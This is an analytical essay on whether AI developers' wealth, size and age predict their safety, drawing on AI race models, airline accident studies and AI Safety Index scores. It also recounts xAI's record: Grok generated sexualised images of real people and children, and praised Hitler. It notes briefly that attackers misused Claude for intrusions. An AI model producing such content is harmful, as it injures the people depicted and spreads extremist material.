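The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
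- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Δ is the lead, the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best.

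Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the most capable team wins with a safety level of

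*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

To win, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, where these two amounts are equal. If it goes any higher, the second team will gain by taking more risk and overtaking it.

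The table works this out for two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follower's capability | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Lead (Δ) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance of disaster | 90% | 20% |

The leader is equally capable in both races, but much safer when its rival is far behind. Suppose that with the large lead it chose a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.8. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to it. It could expect only 0.45 from letting the leader win, so it would compete.

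Adding teams makes a small lead more likely. With µ and *e* both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

### Where today's developers differ from the model

The model doesn't include wealth. Each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't hire more people to improve both speed and safety. In reality, Google has far more money than Anthropic but ranked behind it in November. The model supports the claim that a developer with a long lead has time to wait, which could favour a small lab over a much larger one in a close race.

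The race in the model also has one finish line and one winner. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. This fits the record so far, since the lead changes every few months. A developer that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to risk everything, but the pressure to compete never ends. Askell and colleagues also expect close competition to make cooperation harder, so the model's central result may hold even without a finish line.

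In the model, only the winner's safety matters. But people today use AI systems from many developers at once, and any of those systems could cause harm, so a developer's carelessness can matter even if it never takes the lead.

Each team in the model also chooses only once and can't respond to the others, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. Real developers can see at least some of what their rivals do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Finally, the model has no customers, courts or regulators to punish a careless winner.

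### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more competitors make each company devote a larger share to speed, which raises existential risk. Giving every company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of companies.

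The effect of extra money on safety may depend on how many companies are competing. With few competitors, it can make development safer, because companies spend some of it on safety. Above a critical number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect powerful AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that each company would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. Extra money then makes the race more dangerous.

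*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Danger depends only on how far the more capable company has moved beyond that knowledge. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up while the follower races to draw level. The follower adds no danger by catching up, because a more capable model already exists. If the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

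The result shows why a follower's speed alone doesn't prove that it is reckless, although a real follower can add danger by giving more people access to a capable model, especially if it publishes the weights. The result also reverses the earlier finding about information. When companies can watch and respond to each other, hiding progress makes mutual restraint harder, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, nobody can respond, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages risk-taking.

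Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how racing could affect three equal labs. If they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

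In this model, if all three labs kept racing but raised safety's share of their computing from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%. Even for rich developers, then, a large safety budget is a poor substitute for slowing down. One lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### When competition rewards safety

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI in 2019, explain that competing companies still have good reason to invest in safety if customers can recognise a safer product, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, or regulators punish carelessness. They think this is why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety.

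These incentives are weaker in AI. A bank can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the victims would probably not be the bank's customers. Liability also comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

Whether a developer gains from being careful can depend on its incentives and on how much it trusts its rival to be careful. Suppose two developers each earn 8 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and the careless one earns 10. Each developer then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers begin to avoid a careless developer when a careful one is available, so that the careless one earns 6 instead of 10. A developer can then expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

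Wealth matters mainly because it makes it easier for a developer to be careful when its competitors aren't. Anthropic can delay a training run by six weeks and survive even if no competitor does the same. A lab with a year's cash might not get its next funding round after such a delay. On the other hand, a rich developer may expect to gain more from beating its competitors, which could make it less careful.

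Promises between companies work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which most observers consider less successful. The nuclear body has probably done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

### Profits and accidents at airlines

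Some of the best data on money and safety comes from airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tracked 35 American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left as profit before interest and tax. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

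The pattern also held when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety, and more likely that money problems lead to accidents. An airline short of cash might put off maintenance or rely on less experienced staff.

The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, where a profit margin ten percentage points higher went with roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect. There were too few accidents to prove that the groups differed, but data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed a clear difference. Small size didn't predict more accidents once Rose allowed for profits and operating conditions. Experience may have helped. Airlines that had flown more miles reported far fewer incidents, though the effect of experience on total accidents was unclear.

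*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) again found an inverse relationship, using more data from after the industry's deregulation in 1978. But a study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen suggests that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it.

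The comparison with AI has limits. Airlines make millions of similar flights under detailed government rules, so researchers can measure small changes in accident rates. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. A crash also harms the airline's own passengers, crew and aircraft, so customers, staff and insurers have strong reasons to watch the airline closely, whereas many of the people an AI model could harm have no connection with its developer.

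Profit also means something different at a new research lab, which may have no revenue but billions in the bank. If airlines become less safe because they are short of cash, such a lab has little reason to cut corners just after a funding round and much more reason a year later. If Madsen is right, the riskiest time could be when a lab is just short of a result it has promised investors, even if it still has plenty of money.

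## Do size, funding and age predict safety in practice?

The best available data, the nine scores in the AI Safety Index, show almost no difference between independent labs and incumbents. Which group scores higher depends on whether xAI is classified as an independent lab or an incumbent.

### Independent labs and incumbents

If xAI counts as independent, the six independent labs average 1.21 (Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33). The three incumbents average 1.40 (Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and Alibaba 0.87).

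SpaceX had owned xAI for four months when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Counting xAI as an incumbent instead of an independent lab raises the independent labs' average to 1.32 (6.62 ÷ 5) and lowers the incumbents' average to 1.21 (4.85 ÷ 4).

Chance could easily produce either gap. Three companies picked at random from the nine would match or beat the incumbents' average of 1.40 more than a third of the time (in 30 of the 84 possible combinations).

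The table shows the results of this check for other ways of dividing the companies. The last column shows how many random splits into groups of the same sizes give a gap at least as large in the same direction.

| Division | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Random splits that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, xAI independent | 3 incumbents: 4.20 ÷ 3 = 1.40 | 6 independent labs: 7.27 ÷ 6 = 1.21 | 30 of 84 (36%) |
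| Ownership, xAI in SpaceX | 5 independent labs: 6.62 ÷ 5 = 1.32 | 4 incumbents: 4.85 ÷ 4 = 1.21 | 57 of 126 (45%) |
| Country | 5 US-owned: 8.92 ÷ 5 = 1.78 | 4 others: 2.55 ÷ 4 = 0.64 | 3 of 126 (2%) |
| Index survey | 5 that answered: 9.15 ÷ 5 = 1.83 | 4 that didn't: 2.32 ÷ 4 = 0.58 | 1 of 126 (1%) |
| Best model's weights | 6 private: 9.79 ÷ 6 = 1.63 | 3 public: 1.68 ÷ 3 = 0.56 | 3 of 84 (4%) |
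| Founding year | 6 founded by 2021: 10.02 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | 3 founded in 2023: 1.45 ÷ 3 = 0.48 | 1 of 84 (1%) |
| Founders' aims | 3 whose founders cited AI's dangers: 6.95 ÷ 3 = 2.32 | 6 others: 4.52 ÷ 6 = 0.75 | 1 of 84 (1%) |

Grouping developers by country, age, openness or founders' aims separates their scores far better than grouping them by ownership. The small percentages make this look more certain than it is, because it is easy to find groupings that fit after seeing the scores. Out of a hundred meaningless groupings, about one would be expected to do this well by chance. The survey result is also partly circular, since developers earn credit in the index for answering the survey.

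Grouping developers by their founders' aims also requires judgement. The top group contains Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but xAI might belong there too, because its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years and helped to found OpenAI. Adding xAI lowers the group's average to 1.90 (7.60 ÷ 4).

### Why nine companies can't settle it

All five American companies keep their best model's weights private, and four of them answered the survey. Of the four non-American companies, only Alibaba keeps its best model's weights private and only Z.ai answered. Because these characteristics overlap heavily, an American company's higher score could reflect its country, its closed models or its willingness to answer the survey.

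We can describe each company by five yes-or-no facts: whether it is American, keeps its weights private, answered the survey, is independent, and had founders who cited AI's dangers. The nine companies cover only seven of the 32 possible combinations. To isolate the effect of one fact, we need two companies that differ on it but match on the other four.

For ownership, the only such comparison is between Google DeepMind, which scores 2.01, and the independent labs Anthropic and OpenAI, which do better with an average of 2.47. For country, the only possible pair is Alibaba and xAI, and they match only if xAI counts as part of SpaceX and Musk's warnings are left out. Alibaba scores 0.87 and xAI 0.65, so the Chinese company does slightly better, the opposite of what the averages suggest. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the companies differ in many ways that the five facts leave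 out.

### Correlations with age, size and money

A rank correlation uses more of the information, because it compares the whole order instead of two groups. For age, the calculation starts by ranking the companies from safest to least safe and from oldest to youngest, then squares the difference between each company's two ranks. Anthropic is first on safety but sixth by age, so its difference is 5 and its square is 25. Alibaba, the oldest company but sixth on safety, adds another 25. The nine squares add up to 60, and the formula gives

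1 − (6 × 60) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.50,

or 0.49 after a correction for the three companies founded in 2023.

| Ranking compared with the safety scores | Companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the developer | 9 | 0.49 |
| Age of the developer's owner, where it has one | 9 | 0.31 |
| Group revenue | 8 (no figure for DeepSeek) | 0.45 |
| Staff | 8 (no figure for Mistral) | 0.48 |
| Money raised, independent labs only | 6 | 0.66 |

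All five correlations are positive, so older, larger and richer developers tend to score higher. But with only nine companies, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.7 or stronger one time in twenty. The correlation for age is 0.49, with a plausible range from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so age could have no relationship with the scores or a very strong one.

The results also depend on a few debatable choices. The second row uses SpaceX's founding in 2002 as the starting date for xAI and Google's in 1998 for Google DeepMind. The staff figure includes only xAI's own employees, about 1,200 in 2025. Using SpaceX's whole workforce, which is larger than Anthropic's, would lower the correlation to 0.21. The funding figures include DeepSeek's reported round and are calculated as if xAI were independent.

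The whole relationship between funding and safety scores comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the other four independent labs, the correlation is −0.2, because Z.ai has raised the least and scores the highest. The index is better evidence for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI, two very rich labs, are more careful than their competitors than for the claim that money generally makes labs careful.

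### xAI's safety record

xAI, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026, is the clearest case of a well-funded developer with a poor safety record. Musk started it in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and by the end of 2024 it had raised more than $12 billion.

xAI's August 2025 safety framework contains numerical limits, which most companies avoid. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found some of its threat analysis useful, but they also found that it names nobody with clear authority to decide, creates no oversight body, and doesn't connect a breached limit to a decision about release. METR had credited xAI with a condition for halting a release, so the two groups probably applied different standards. The Information reported that xAI had broken its safety policy when it released a coding model.

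For most of 2025, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly had two or three people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. That is one team member for every 28 to 42 million users. Staff outside the team may also have worked on safety, but even ten times as many people would have made up less than 3% of xAI's workforce.

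Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company ignored repeated warnings. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim's lawsuit alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. The claim has not yet been tested in court.

Grok had two widely reported failures in 2025. In May it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing those instructions, which most developers still don't do. On July 8, after an update intended to make its answers less liberal, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed code that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI launched its next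 model, Grok 4, on July 9.

The most serious failure began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children, according to the Future of Life Institute. A separate analysis of one day counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed.

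xAI's response came in stages:

- On January 4 the company warned that it would punish users who asked Grok for illegal content. It announced no change to the model.
- On January 9 it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make the images for free elsewhere in X and in the Grok app.
- In mid-January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and the company said it had stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothes. Journalists found that the separate Grok app could still do it and that users could post the results on X.
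- In March it restricted image generation in the app to subscribers.

Even so, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on the platform. Charging for a feature makes abusers easier to identify, but it doesn't stop the model from doing what they ask. When journalists asked for comment, xAI often sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

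### What regulators did

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking Grok in January. All three restored access within about three weeks, and Malaysia and the Philippines did so after promises of new protections. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). In February the British data protection regulator began examining whether xAI had misused personal data (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images*, 2026). French authorities searched X's Paris offices the same day. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes the search as a move from voluntary talks to criminal enforcement.

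Regulators have taken much longer to reach firm conclusions. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its investigation of X was still open in October, nine months after it began, when Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had also found that accounts that hadn't completed an age check could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, which suggests it can act quickly when a regulator identifies a specific fault.

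The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year, but a company that chooses what its assessment covers can leave out its riskiest product. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking EU rules on online platforms, partly because of its misleading account badges. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to overturn the fine, and that in July it intervened in a lawsuit accusing xAI of running gas turbines without a permit. Such government support makes a company less likely to pay for its failures, which weakens one of the main financial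 reasons to be careful.

Most of this record concerns abuse and offensive content, which a company could handle badly while guarding well against biological weapons. But xAI's safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks also did badly in FAR.AI's tests, and its published evaluations left out automated AI research.

### Anthropic and xAI compared

Anthropic and xAI are both young American companies with private weights and enormous funding, yet their scores are 2.01 points apart. That is 86% of the 2.33-point gap between the best and worst companies in the index.

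| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2021 | 2023 |
| Staff | About 5,300 (Sept 2026) | About 1,200 (2025) |
| Revenue | $33bn (Jan–Sept 2026) | $3.2bn (2025, including X) |
| Control | Trust chooses most directors; founders hold 50.1% of most votes | SpaceX, controlled by Musk |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes | Dropped by May 2024 |
| First full safety framework | September 2023 | August 2025 |
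| Whistleblowing policy | Published | Not published |
| AI Safety Index score | 2.66 | 0.65 |

The two-year difference in age between Anthropic and xAI explains little, because both published their first full framework about two and a half years after they were founded. Unlike Anthropic, xAI had several other companies' frameworks to copy by then. It also had far more money than Anthropic, which had raised only around $1.5 billion when it published its framework.

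The founders' purposes probably matter more than size, funding or age. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around safety, and they recruited people who cared about it. Musk said in 2023 that xAI would seek the truth and avoid political correctness, which he considered dangerous. Refusing requests is hard to reconcile with that aim, and the company later marketed a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator. But a founder's concern about AI isn't enough by itself. Musk supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted a gap between his statements and xAI's conduct.

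The two companies' customers also give them different incentives. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may cancel a contract if a model embarrasses them. Grok reaches many of its users through a social network, where shocking content attracts attention. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed protections, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. This is an opinion about motives, but the commercial incentive is real. That incentive also affects how often things go wrong, because Anthropic had no image generator attached to a social network for people to abuse.

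Anthropic has had serious incidents of its own. In September 2025 it discovered that attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the organisations affected and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail. Press reports have also linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model. Anthropic was much more open about the hacking than about the strike, so its transparency seems to depend on the subject.

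Finally, the companies differ in who can say no to the person in charge. Anthropic's trust has weaknesses, but it can change the board, and the company's policy gives named people responsibility for safety decisions. At xAI, nearly everything depends on Musk. All 11 researchers who founded the company with him had left by the end of March 2026, so it lost their experience and probably some willingness to disagree.

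xAI also offers a rough before-and-after test of wealth, since it became part of a much richer company in February 2026. Its index grade fell from a D to an F, and its models did badly in tests in July and December. SpaceX's money evidently didn't bring a quick improvement. But the index changed between editions and the deepfakes began before the merger, so it is hard to tell whether the new owner made any difference.

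### What a proper test would need

A convincing study would need many more companies. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 29 companies to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. For a correlation of 0.3 they would need about 85, but there are fewer frontier developers than that.

Following the same companies over time would help more than adding a few more companies to the comparison. Rose could separate the effects of profit and good management because her data covered 35 airlines over 30 years. In AI, researchers could measure a developer's safety work every few months, then check whether it changed after a funding round, a merger or a fall in cash. This would compare each developer with itself, holding its country and its founders' original aims constant.

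The sample would also have to include the companies the index leaves out. The Institute selects companies mainly by capability, so the small developers it covers are unusually successful. Moonshot is missing despite its strong models, and so are all the new research labs. A poorly funded lab that skipped safety tests and then failed would not appear in the data.

Researchers would need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on how much a company publishes. An outside organisation could run the same private tests on every new model, including the cheap ones, and compare models of similar ability. Researchers would have to adjust incident counts for the number of users and the kind of product. Companies would also have to report incidents under the same definition, because otherwise a company could look more dangerous just by reporting more honestly.

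An auditor could collect the detailed figures on safety staff and computing that developers keep confidential, along with the number of days testers had before each release. The auditor could publish the results without revealing trade secrets. Researchers could then find out whether rich companies spend more on safety, and whether the spending changes how their models behave.

The best evidence might come from a downturn. If investors suddenly lost interest in AI, independent labs would run short of money, while Google and Meta would still have their advertising income. If the labs then cut safety testing much more than Google and Meta did, that would be strong evidence that funding affects safety. But researchers could measure those cuts only if someone had started collecting the figures before the downturn.
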